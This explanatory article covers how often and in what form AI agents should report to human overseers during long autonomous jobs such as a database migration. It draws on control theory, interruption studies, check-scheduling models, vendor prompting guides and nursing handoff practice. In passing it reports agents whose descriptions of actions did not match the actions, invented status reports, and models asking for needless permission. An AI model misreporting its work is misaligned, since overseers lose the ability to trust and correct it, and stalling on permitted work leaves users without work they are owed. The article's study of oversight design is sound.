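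She could divide the copying into smaller stages, such as twelve tables at a time. How small they should be depends on how often the agent goes wrong and how long a check takes. Petridis and colleagues propose another option, in which the agent first completes a "test run", a miniature version of the whole job. Their example is a literature review that goes through every step with only a few papers. The database agent could take 100 customers through copying, comparison, settings and tests in a few minutes. The engineer might then see the swapped dates before the agent had copied the other customers. But the test run would miss the website slowdown, because such a small copy wouldn't cause it.

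### Reporting by the clock

When reports come at fixed intervals, the engineer knows when to expect them. If one is due at noon, she can set aside time to read it, and she will notice if it doesn't come.

Reporting at intervals also limits how long an error can go unseen. With hourly reports, an error occurs at most 60 minutes before the next report, and 30 minutes before it on average. This is true even if the agent hasn't noticed the error, because the clock triggers the report. But a report that contains only "No problems found" is no better than a heartbeat at revealing an error the agent hasn't noticed, so the report needs to include evidence such as the ten copied orders.

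A reporting interval has to be measured in time. If a developer sets it as a number of steps, an agent that spends three hours waiting for one command to finish won't send a report in that time.

The drawback of fixed intervals is that the timing of reports doesn't depend on the work. An agent that reports hourly will send a report even if nothing has changed, and may not report a change until 59 minutes after it happens.

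### Three times the error

Control engineers have calculated how much worse a controller performs when it acts on a fixed schedule, regardless of what has happened. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) studies a controller that tries to hold a randomly disturbed quantity near zero. The controller can measure and correct the quantity either at regular times or only when the quantity has moved a set distance.

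The same mathematics describes an overseer whose picture of the work drifts from the truth. Suppose the agent has forecast when it will finish. At each step, the expected finish time moves a minute earlier or later with equal chance, which makes it a random walk. A report gives the engineer the new forecast and brings her error back to zero. We can measure her error by averaging, over time, the squared difference between her forecast and the current expected finish time. Squaring treats early and late errors the same and gives large errors extra weight.

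If the difference is x before a step, its square afterwards is either (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², and these average x² + 1. The squared error therefore grows by one per step on average. With a report every nine steps, it averages 0 just after a report, then 1, 2 and so on up to 8. The mean of those nine numbers is 4.

Now suppose the agent reports only when the forecast is wrong by three minutes. The squared error is then 9, and since it grows by one per step on average, reaching it takes nine steps on average. The agent sends as many reports as before, but the engineer's error is usually small:

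| Forecast is wrong by | Steps spent there between reports, on average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 3 | 0 |
| 1 minute, early or late | 4 | 1 |
| 2 minutes, early or late | 2 | 4 |

The mean is (3 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 9, or 4/3, which is a third of the error under the fixed schedule.

The general result follows in the same way. Suppose the drift changes continuously and its square grows by an average of one unit per unit of time. If the agent reports every h units of time, the expected squared error rises steadily from 0 to h between reports, so its mean is h/2. If the agent instead reports when the drift reaches a distance d in either direction, the average time between reports is d², so the two methods produce reports at the same average rate when d² = h.

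The share of time that the drift spends at each distance forms a triangle, highest at zero and falling in a straight line to nothing at d. (In the table, the walk spends three steps at zero, two at one minute late and one at two minutes late.) The height of the triangle at x is (d − |x|)/d², so the mean squared error is

∫ x² (d − |x|)/d² dx = d²/6 = h/6

with the integral running from −d to d. A fixed schedule would need three times as many reports to do equally well.

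Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger ratio, 4.7, but it compares different kinds of correction as well as different schedules. Their event-based controller returned the quantity to zero at once, while the conventional controller applied a steady correction between measurements. The ratio is 3 when both controllers reset the quantity to zero, which is similar to a report bringing the engineer fully up to date. They found that event-based control had a larger advantage when deviations caused further deviations and measurements were far apart. An agent's wrong assumption can similarly lead to growing errors if the agent keeps building on it.

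Later mathematical work supports the threshold rule. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to noisy measurements and proves that the rule is optimal for a single drifting quantity. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) attributes the weakness of periodic sampling to its failure to adapt to the system's behavior, which can produce samples when little needs attention.

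### Drift the agent can't see

The threshold works only if the sender can see the drift. *Sampling for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over an Unreliable Channel* (2023) calls this "signal-aware" sampling. In "signal-agnostic" sampling, the timing doesn't depend on the signal.

An agent can detect some of its drift by comparing its current forecast with the last one it sent, and it can report when they differ by more than 20 minutes. It can check at fixed times instead of continuously. Åström and Bernhardsson found that this works nearly as well, provided that the checks are much more frequent than the reports.

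The swapped dates are different because the agent is as mistaken as the engineer. It believes the drift is zero, so the threshold never triggers a report. If the hidden error grew like a random walk whose variance increased by 1 each hour, an agent that reported only at the end of six hours would leave a mean squared error of 6/2 = 3. Hourly reports that revealed the truth would reduce this to 1/2. The fixed schedule now has one-sixth the error, although it sends six times as many reports.

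The calculation is therefore a good argument for event-triggered reports about anything the agent can measure, such as its speed, the money it has spent or the number of tables left to copy. It doesn't justify relying on the agent to report its own misunderstandings. Real faults also may not behave like random walks. The slow website was a sudden change, and an agent should report sudden changes as soon as it detects them.

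### The overseer's own work

The engineer's own tasks rarely end when the agent's do. At 1:00, when the agent finishes copying, she may be halfway through tracing a fault in another program. Bailey and Konstan (2006) suggest that the timing of an interruption matters because, between tasks, people have released the mental resources they needed for one and haven't yet committed them to the next.

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested this with 16 students. Beforehand, 25 other people watched recordings of similar computer tasks and marked where one action ended and another began. Their agreement ranged from 60% to 80%, and the researchers used the marks to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. The students then corrected documents, summarised short films and searched for publications. During most tasks a news item filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline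 for it before continuing. The predicted good moments were just after a correction or just before saving a finished summary, and the bad ones were in the middle of typing a correction or watching the film.

The students rated each task on scales from 0 to 5:

| Rating | Worst moments compared with best | Random moments compared with best |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 56% higher | 43% higher |
| Frustration | 49% higher | 20% higher |
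| Time pressure | 55% higher | 37% higher |

They also rated the interrupting program as 43% more respectful of their work at the best moments than at the worst. But only time pressure differed reliably between the best moments and random ones. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people resumed them, although the software recorded times only to the nearest second. The film may also have exaggerated the results, because the news item covered the picture while the narration continued. The experiment is evidence that good timing makes interruptions less unpleasant, but it provides little evidence about whether people get more done.

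A researcher watched each student's screen and sent the news item by hand at the right moment. An agent would need software to find such moments. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) tested statistical models for detecting breaks in a person's work. The models detected breaks reasonably well but were worse than expected at distinguishing large breaks from small ones. In a second study, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications arrived at breaks than when they arrived immediately.

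### Holding a message back

If a system waits for a break in the user's work before delivering a message, the message may never arrive. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a remedy called bounded deferral. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the system holds it until she is free, up to a maximum delay.

The delay can often be short. Horvitz and colleagues examined 4,803 busy spells among 113 employees of their company over three working days. The employees had set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

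A message may wait longer than that average suggests, because it is more likely to arrive during a long busy spell than a short one. The spells varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, so a message that arrives at a random moment while someone is busy would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is still a small delay.

Horvitz and colleagues compared a week of two employees' incoming email with the times when each person was busy. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have cut the number that reached them while busy from 20 to 4 for one, and from 80 to none for the other. These figures were calculated from records, so they don't show how the two would have felt about the delay or whether it would have done any harm. The rules for identifying busy times may also miss concentration that continues after someone stops typing. In a separate analysis of video recordings,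 the periods when an interruption would be disruptive lasted an average of 202 seconds for a software developer and 21 seconds for a program manager.

The maximum delay should depend on the message. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the length of the delay as something to optimise. The agent could reasonably hold a question about cancelled orders for four minutes, especially if it has other tables to copy meanwhile, but it should report immediately that the website has stopped taking payments.

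Batching holds messages and delivers them together at fixed times. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 237 smartphone owners in India. After a week of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four arrangements for two weeks: notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or never. Participants could still open any app to check for messages.

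People who received notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, less stressed, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who received them as usual. People who received no notifications gained few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and more fear of missing something. An engineer whose agent never contacts her might feel much the same.

The results come from people's own daily ratings, and *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a post about the trial, adds that the researchers took no objective measures of learning or memory. The researchers excluded another 108 people who began the trial but completed too few surveys, though these people dropped out at similar rates whether or not the trial changed their notifications. The trial also concerned ordinary phone notifications. A person can usually read a friend's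 message six hours late without harm, but an agent can do a great deal of work in that time.

Batching works well for an agent's status reports and minor questions. The agent can write a report when it finishes a task, and the software can deliver it at the engineer's next break or with the next batch. A report that no longer needs a decision can wait until the end of the day.

### Check-ins that people ask for

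The professionals in Petridis and colleagues' study wrote instructions asking an AI to report at intervals, at task boundaries and when something happened. One wanted a document updated every 24 hours with findings, prototypes and screen recordings. Another, a researcher planning a literature review, told the AI to show her its scheme for classifying papers and to "schedule regular pings" about anything ambiguous. She had first written a plain list of tasks, but its "finality" intimidated her, so she added points at which the AI needed her approval to continue.

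Some participants wanted check-ins to slow the AI down so they could keep up with it. One compared long delays to steering a rover on Mars, where an instruction takes 18 minutes to arrive and the sender may already have pressed the wrong button. Participants let human colleagues work longer between check-ins. One told a colleague that they would check in at their next meeting, in two weeks.

They also wanted to avoid having to manage the agent constantly. Petridis and colleagues conclude that check-ins should be infrequent and easy to deal with, and suggest that an agent prepare the decision while it waits. An agent unsure about including unpublished papers, for example, could outline the review both with and without them. The engineer's agent could prepare one copy with the cancelled orders and one without, if the test server has room for both.

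The participants all worked at the same large technology company, so other people may want different check-ins.

### Combining the schedules

The three schedules fail in different ways, so an agent can combine them to cover each other's gaps. By default, it reports at task boundaries. It reports a listed event at once, or after a short delay if the event can wait. If the agent goes a set maximum time without reporting, the surrounding software requires a report. The software should track the time because an agent stuck in a loop may not notice that an hour has passed.

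With a maximum silence of 90 minutes, the rehearsal produces six reports, the same number as the hourly schedule:

| Time | Why the agent reports | What the engineer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | Event | The copying is slowing the website |
| 12:10 | Maximum silence | The delivery dates are wrong |
| 1:00 | Boundary | The copy is complete and ready to test |
| 1:45 | Boundary | The comparison is complete |
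| 3:10 | Boundary | The programs have their new settings |
| 4:00 | Boundary and final report | The test results |

She hears about the website at once and sees the swapped dates after an hour, which is ten minutes later than with hourly reports. Four of the six reports also describe a finished stage. The longest an agent may go without reporting should be shorter when undetected errors would be hard to undo. Each report triggered by that limit should include evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgment of its work, such as orders that the software picks at random.

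Most of the evidence for this rule comes from outside the supervision of AI agents. The threshold result is a mathematical proof about drifting quantities, and the studies of interruptions used news items, email and phone notifications. Petridis and colleagues propose milestones and ambiguities as triggers for an agent's check-ins, but they haven't built or evaluated a system that uses them. Kirmayr and colleagues' experiment in the mock-up car comes closer to testing the rule, because people preferred getting results from an AI assistant as it completed each step to silence. But the assistant's responses were scripted and each request took less than a minute, so the experiment can't show how long an agent can safely stay silent during a six-hour run.

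## How can the best moments for a check be calculated?

An engineer who wants reports at task boundaries, and a maximum time between them, still has to decide how finely to divide the work. Frequent checks use up her time, but if checks are rare, the agent may build on a mistake for hours. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a scheduling problem and calculate when to check so that the whole job would be done correctly in the least time.

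### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing AI agents for jobs such as booking a trip, editing an image and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of them dealt with errors in the same four stages:

1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they had asked for.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
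3. Correct: they told the agent what to change.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

Not everyone followed the pattern. One person who knew the cooking game Overcooked well skipped part of the history, and some people preferred to fix small errors by hand. Some results were also hard to call right or wrong, such as a slightly more expensive hotel in a better location. The model leaves these cases out. It assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong, that the user reviews the steps in order, and that one error spoils every step after it.

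### The recursion

Suppose a job has N steps and the engineer has just confirmed that everything up to step i is right. Let V(i) be the time she should expect to spend on the rest if she checks at the best moments. If her next check comes after step j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm a result, D to diagnose one step, F to correct an error and R to redo one step.

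Every check adds C to the total. If there is no error, she continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, she examines m − i steps to find it, corrects it, and waits for the agent to redo everything from m to j. She then knows the work is right up to step m − 1, but the repeated steps may go wrong again. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks, and V(N) is zero.

The formula omits the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop F when they look for the best schedule, because each error needs correcting no matter when the user finds it.

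Dynamic programming solves a large problem by solving its smallest parts first and reusing the answers. Here the smallest part is the last step, where the only choice is to check at the end. With two steps left there are two choices, and the value of the last step is already known. Working backwards takes 78 comparisons for a 12-step job, which has 2,048 possible schedules. The only complication is that an error in the first step sends the engineer back to i, so V(i) appears on both sides of its own equation and has to be solved for.

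### A job with two steps

Suppose the agent copies a table and then converts its dates, and each step succeeds 90% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one minute.

With only the second step left, the engineer spends a minute confirming. One time in ten she also spends a minute diagnosing and a minute waiting, and is then back where she started:

V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V(1))

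This gives V(1) = 1.2 / 0.9, or 1.33 minutes. If she checks after each step, she does this twice, which takes 2.67 minutes.

If she checks only at the end, an error in the first step (10%) means diagnosing one step, redoing two and starting again. An error in the second step alone (9%) means diagnosing two, redoing one and having one step left. Calling the total E,

E = 1 + 0.10 × (3 + E) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33)

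which gives E = 1.69 / 0.9, or 1.88 minutes. The single check is faster.

| Success per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 minutes | 2.67 minutes |
| 61.8% | 5.71 minutes | 5.71 minutes |
| 50% | 8.5 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures assume that she keeps to the same schedule after an error. If p is the chance that a step succeeds, the two schedules tie when p² + p = 1, or when p is about 62%. Below that, the first step fails often enough to be worth checking before the agent builds on it.

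The earlier check is also more useful when redoing a step takes longer. If redoing a step takes R minutes and the other times stay at one minute, checking after the first step saves time when (1 − p) × R is greater than p². At 90% success, it saves time when redoing a step takes more than 8.1 minutes.

Longer jobs favour it too. With one-minute costs and 90% success, a single check at the end is best for jobs of up to four steps. At five steps, it takes 4.68 minutes, while adding a check after the third step brings this down to 4.43. By 12 steps the difference is large:

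| Schedule for 12 steps | Expected time |
|---|---|
| One check at the end | 17.2 minutes |
| A check after every step | 16.0 minutes |
| The best schedule, a check after every three steps | 10.4 minutes |

All 12 steps go right only 28% of the time, so a single check at the end usually finds an error, often one from an early step.

### More reliable agents

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a simpler formula for a similar problem, in which the agent redoes the whole stretch of work since the last check if it contains an error. If ε is the chance that a step goes wrong and a check costs as much as c steps, checking every k steps makes the total cost of n steps

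(n / k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k

The last part is there because a stretch of k steps needs 1 / (1 − ε)^k attempts on average. When errors are rare, the best k is close to √(c / ε), because checks add about c / k per step, repeated work adds about εk, and the total is lowest when these are equal. An agent that makes a hundredth as many errors therefore needs checks about a tenth as often.

If a check takes as much work as one step, the exact formula gives a check every 2.6 steps at a 10% error rate, every 9.5 at 1% and every 31 at 0.1%. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulated 16-step editing job, where their model checked nearly every step when the success rate was 70% or lower, but only at the end when it was 99%.

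A person's check usually takes far longer than one of the agent's steps. If the engineer needs five minutes and the agent takes five seconds per step, c is 60, and at a 0.1% error rate she should check about every 217 steps, or 18 minutes. This assumes a minute of her time is worth the same as a minute of the agent's. If her time is worth ten times as much, the interval grows to about 530 steps, or 44 minutes.

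Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check took 0.874 times as much work as a step. The rule, fixed in advance, was to check every four steps, which they predicted would take the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain. Over 100 new chains, the measured figure was also 25.2. But software that could calculate the right answer did the checking, so the test shows that the arithmetic works when checks are reliable and gives little evidence about human overseers.

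The engineer doesn't need a precise estimate of ε. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, with a 10% error rate and c = 1, a 12-step job takes the equivalent of 22.2, 21.9 or 22.9 steps if it is checked every two, three or four steps. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a similarly small difference from training a language model on 504 processors, where the operators saved their progress regularly in case of a breakdown. With an interval 1.4 times the calculated best, the total overhead from saving and lost work was 1.82%, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

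A more serious error is that both models assume a check takes the same effort however much work it covers. Zhao and colleagues show that checking every step is best if the effort is strictly proportional to the number of steps. An engineer who reads every line has just as much to read if she waits, and she finds errors later. Infrequent checks make sense when she can judge a whole stretch of work at once, for instance by comparing ten orders.

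### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and played Overcooked (16 steps). They did each task twice, once with only a final check and once with the model's intermediate checks as well. Each of these six trials contained one planted error, copied from mistakes that real agents had made. Participants also did a seventh trial with no error, so that they wouldn't always expect one.

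The average time fell from 264.70 seconds to 228.86, a saving of 13.54%. It fell by 17.44% for shopping, 7.46% for image editing and 15.64% for Overcooked. Where the error occurred made more difference than the task:

| Position of the error | Time with intermediate checks, compared with one check at the end |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Midway | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. One said of finding an error at the end, "I don't know which step to check."

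The planted errors probably affected the size of the saving. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues gave the model, about a third of runs would contain no error at all, and extra checks only lengthen those runs. But first errors would tend to come early. In Overcooked, with 93% success per step, 44% of them would fall in the first five steps and only 20% in the last five. These effects work in opposite directions, so 13.54% isn't a reliable estimate of the saving in ordinary use.

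More than 31 of the 36 seconds saved must also have come from the agent redoing less work, because people's diagnosis time fell by only about four seconds per task and they spent longer on confirmations with the intermediate schedule. That helps someone who is waiting at the screen, but an engineer who writes other software in the meantime gains much less, and each check interrupts her. Some of the agent's time was probably calculated, so the participants may not have waited through all of it. Seven trials of about 247 seconds would take nearly 29 minutes, but the sessions lasted about 15.

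### Calculated checks and regular ones

The participants compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, a baseline Zhou and colleagues chose because most current agents work that way. The experiment is good evidence that intermediate checks help when there is an early error to catch, but it can't show whether checks at calculated moments are better than checks every few steps or at each task boundary.

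They compared more schedules in a simulation. In each alternative, every step had the same chance of being followed by a check, and they varied that chance to give from about one check per task to one after every step. They ran each schedule 5,000 times. Tasks took a long time with very few checks or very many, and the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. Both used the same number of checks, so choosing the number well accounted for most of the benefit. The simulation also used the model's assumptions, under which its schedule is the best possible, so that schedule was almost certain to be the fastest. The simulation didn't include checks at regular intervals or at task boundaries.

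Checks at regular intervals would probably have worked about as well. When all steps are equally risky and take equally long, the model's checks are nearly evenly spaced, as in the 12-step job, which had a check every three steps.

The calculation is more useful when some steps are riskier than others. In another simulation, the agent succeeded 90% of the time on the first five steps, 75% on the next four and 95% on the last seven, and the model put more checks among the four risky steps. The engineer could do much the same without the formula if she knew which steps were risky, but people can misjudge risk. Many participants regarded shopping as trivial and expected few checks, although the agent failed more often per step there than in the other two tasks.

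### Errors that come back

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the first error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the typical first error began 18% of the way through. That supports an early check, but their method favours early answers because an AI model labelled the errors under instructions to find the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. Nobody measured how well the model agreed with human labellers across the study. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs, and the model's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of them. It was earlier than theirs in 37 runs and later in 11.

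Their results also cast doubt on the assumption in Zhou and colleagues' model that a redone step has the same chance of success as before, as if errors were random slips. In 56 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its earlier state would only repeat the fault, because it lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop. If the engineer's instructions give the wrong date format, for example, the agent will convert every table wrongly until she changes them. A first check should therefore cover the agent's understanding of the job, and can come before the agent has done much work.

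### Overseers who tire

The model assumes that people notice every error, however many checks they have already done. But people may approve more carelessly after many prompts, so the schedule it calculates as best may include more checks than they can do carefully.

Suppose the engineer catches 95% of errors at her first check, and five percentage points fewer at each later one. In the 12-step job, only the final check can catch an error in the last step. She misses it 5% of the time if that is her only check, 20% if it is her fourth and 60% if it is her twelfth. Later checks can also catch earlier errors, because those errors spoil the later results. These rates are invented, but they show why accounting for missed errors as well would lead to a schedule with fewer checks, placed where a mistake would matter most.

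But if she misses errors at a steady rate, extra checks can help. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect for checks that err independently. If 10% of steps are wrong and a check misses half of the wrong ones but never rejects a right one, 5.3% of accepted steps are still wrong after one check and 2.7% after two. A tired person's two looks at the same screen aren't independent, so a colleague or a separate program would be a better second reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest dividing long or high-stakes jobs into shifts so overseers can rest.

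The model also assumes that the user can tell what the agent did. In the study of eight people, the most common error was that the agent's description of an action didn't match the action, so the user needs to check the results as well as the agent's list of steps.

### Steps that nobody can undo

The model counts only time, and every wrong step in it can be redone. Suppose the second step of the two-step job deletes the original table. If the copy is wrong, the engineer can't recover by repeating the deletion.

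Adding even a small harm to the formula can change the schedule. With a 90% success rate and the formula's other times set to one minute, a check between the two steps is worthwhile once deleting the original after a bad copy would lose her more than about seven extra minutes. Greater reliability justifies longer gaps between ordinary checks, but if the deletion would lose her 10,000 minutes, this check is worth making unless the copy fails less than about once in 10,000 times.

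A check after the copying still can't catch a mistake in the deletion, such as a command that names the wrong table. In the model, the user can inspect only finished steps, so the engineer also needs an approval request that shows her the exact command before it runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. For the database move, the engineer could first require approval for the deletion, then use the calculation only to space the checks on the earlier steps.

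## What should a report say, and what do developers ask for?

A well-timed check helps only if the agent shows the engineer what she needs to judge the work. What an agent reports depends partly on standing instructions from the company that built the product around it. Model developers publish prompting guides with sample instructions for those companies to copy. OpenAI has changed its advice on progress reports with almost every model since August 2025.

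### OpenAI's guides

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, describes an agent that restates the user's goal, sets out a plan, reports each step as it works and finishes with a summary. OpenAI had trained the model to write such updates and argued that they help more on longer runs. But Cursor, which tested the model before its release, found that status updates and closing summaries, though relevant, disrupted users' flow, so it reduced the model's overall wordiness.

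Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) based the timing of updates on events as well as on a count of steps or tool calls. The agent should write one or two sentences every few tool calls if something meaningful has changed, and at least one update every six steps or eight tool calls. Each update should include a concrete outcome, so "still working" isn't enough. Before a long silent stretch, the agent should explain why it will be quiet and when it will report back, so the user can more easily tell an expected silence from a crash. The closing recap should mark each planned item as done, or as closed with a reason.

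OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* dropped the count from its sample instructions. They tell the agent to send an update only when it starts a major phase or discovers something that changes the plan, and to avoid narrating routine tool calls such as reading a file. For complex jobs, OpenAI suggests a short overview followed by up to five points, labelled what changed, where, risks, next steps and open questions.

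OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* repeats the rule about routine tool calls, but its sample for programming agents specifies an update roughly every 30 seconds. That might suit someone watching the screen, but it would produce about 720 updates over the six-hour rehearsal of the database move. A company that copied both samples into one product would give its agent conflicting instructions.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* concentrates on the agent's first and last messages and has no rule about routine tool calls. It has the agent open a longer task with a sentence or two about its first step, mainly to make the product seem more responsive. A sample for business readers puts the conclusion first, then the reasoning, then the caveats.

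By GPT-6, OpenAI was more concerned with agents that stopped too often. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the agent first does all the work it already has permission to do, so that the user approves a concrete result. The database agent would prepare and test everything for the switch before asking the engineer to approve it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* allows four reasons to stop and ask:

- the scope of the task has changed significantly
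- the agent can't continue
- the user has to make a decision
- the next action is irreversible or destructive

In other cases the agent makes a reasonable, reversible assumption, carries on and tells the user what it assumed.

OpenAI also wants the final answer to make sense to someone who has read none of the updates, because the product collapses them when the final answer appears. If the agent mentions a side effect only in an update at 2 a.m., the engineer may never see it. In its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI asks agents to control and communicate their side effects.

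### Anthropic's guides

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives similar reasons for pausing: a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. The first sentence of the final report should state what happened or what the agent found. Anthropic recommends shortening the report by dropping details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, which is close to the value-of-information test. It advises against compressing it into fragments and abbreviations, and tells the agent to choose a clear report over a short one.

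When an agent has worked unwatched overnight, its final message is the first the reader sees of that work. Anthropic therefore wants the message to give the outcome first, then the one or two things the agent needs from the reader, each explained as if new. The agent should leave out labels it made up while working. For example, an engineer who reads that "the B2 batch passed" won't know that B2 was the agent's name for the order tables.

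The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, reported too little, unlike the wordy GPT-5. Anthropic reports that the model writes fewer updates during long runs, so users may see it go quiet for minutes or get a final message that covers only the last step. Developers can first check that their product displays the updates, because the default setting leaves them out. They can then delete old instructions, such as "hold all findings for the final response", that they wrote to quiet earlier models. A company that changes models should therefore test its agent's reports again.

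Anthropic acknowledges in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that stopping for human input during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for alternatives, such as asking a question while continuing to work or making its choices clear and reversible. But it thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

These documents show what the two companies want from their agents and which habits they have noticed, but not whether the recommended reports improve oversight. OpenAI bases its advice on internal testing and work with business partners. Anthropic says that having the agent check its claims against tool results nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests. Neither company reports an experiment on whether overseers who receive these reports catch more mistakes. The companies' agreement is also weak evidence,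 since both hear from customers who dislike interruptions.

### Questions that don't stop the work

A model that calls a tool normally waits for the result, so a question to the user halts the run. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes an alternative for GPT-6 Astra and later models:

1. The agent sends a question through a tool that doesn't make it wait.
2. The surrounding software shows the question to the user and keeps it pending.
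3. The agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.
4. When its next step does depend on the answer, the agent calls a second tool that waits for it.
5. The software returns the answer. If the user dismisses the question or takes too long, the software can return an explicit "no answer" instead.

Suppose the agent finds 52,000 cancelled orders at 1 a.m. and doesn't know whether to copy them. It can ask immediately and work on other tables for two hours before it needs an answer, because it copies the order tables last.

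The explicit "no answer" keeps the agent from waiting all night. OpenAI lets the model decide what to do next, but an engineer can set a default in advance. The agent can copy the cancelled orders by default, because she can delete them later. If the question is whether to delete the old database, the default has to be to keep it.

Anthropic gives similar advice in its sample instructions for Fable 5.1. An agent with a question is told to first do all the work that doesn't depend on the answer. It should then state an assumption and continue, unless a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. In that case, it should deliver the finished part and put the question at the end of the same message. If a reply may take a long time, Anthropic lets developers shut the program down and resume later from the saved session.

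An agent can also ask too little. Anthropic found that telling the model nobody is watching makes it ask for needless permission much less often, but warns that these instructions can also make it less likely to ask about an ambiguous request.

### The order of a report

A nurse who phones a doctor at night has much the same task as an agent that wakes an engineer. Many hospitals teach nurses a structure called SBAR, adapted from the US Navy, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. An agent could use it to warn about a filling disk:

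| Part | What it covers | In the database run |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What is happening now | The new server's disk will be full at about 2:30 |
| Background | The facts needed to understand it | It was 70% full at midnight and 82% at 1:00, and the copying ends at 3:30 |
| Assessment | What the sender thinks it means | The copying can't finish without more space |
| Recommendation | What the receiver should do | Add 100 GB before 2:00 |

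The last two parts require the sender to state a judgement. A nurse who only reads out measurements leaves a half-awake doctor to work out whether they matter, and an agent that reports only that the disk is 82% full leaves its overseer with the same problem.

De Meester and colleagues (2013) compared 16 wards of a Belgian hospital before and after nurses learned SBAR. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while unplanned admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8. Nurses may have gotten help sooner, but the study had no comparison wards, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the difference.

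A review of 11 studies by Müller and colleagues (2018) found more mixed results. Of 26 patient outcomes, eight improved significantly and 11 improved without a reported statistical test. Six didn't change significantly, and one got worse. The reviewers judged the evidence moderate, and strongest for phone calls. Hospitals usually introduce SBAR together with training, so it is hard to separate the effect of the structure from that of teaching nurses to speak up.

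In a written message, the request should move up to follow the situation directly, because a locked phone may show only the first two lines. A doctor on a call hears all four parts within a minute and can answer immediately, but an engineer may not see a message for hours. The agent should therefore also say what will happen, and when, if the engineer doesn't reply. It can put the details behind a link.

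The agent should also state how sure it is and what it hasn't checked. People in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers when the display linked each claim to evidence, so a link alone doesn't prevent misplaced trust. An agent that reports "Row counts match, but nobody has compared the contents" shows the engineer how much the evidence covers.

### Graded warnings

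One way to express confidence is to grade warnings by how likely the problem is. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for signs of a particular condition. An automatic monitor alerted them, using colours or spoken words to show how likely the condition was. The study found that the monitor could improve performance on both tasks, and that graded alerts could help people divide their attention without necessarily demanding more of it.

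Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) later compared graded alarms with ordinary on/off alarms. People trusted the graded alarms more, followed them more often, and did better at both the alarm task and their other work.

Grades can also help with the program that gave 495 false warnings about dangerous steps along with 95 real ones. A company can have it use two grades instead of raising its threshold and missing 19 more dangers. The program labels a warning "likely" if it passes the higher threshold and "possible" if it passes only the lower one. As before, a real warning saves 120 minutes, and every warning takes five minutes to deal with.

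| Grade | Real warnings | False warnings | Share that are real | Average saving per warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 76 | About 50 | 61% | 73 minutes |
| Possible | 19 | About 445 | 4% | 5 minutes |

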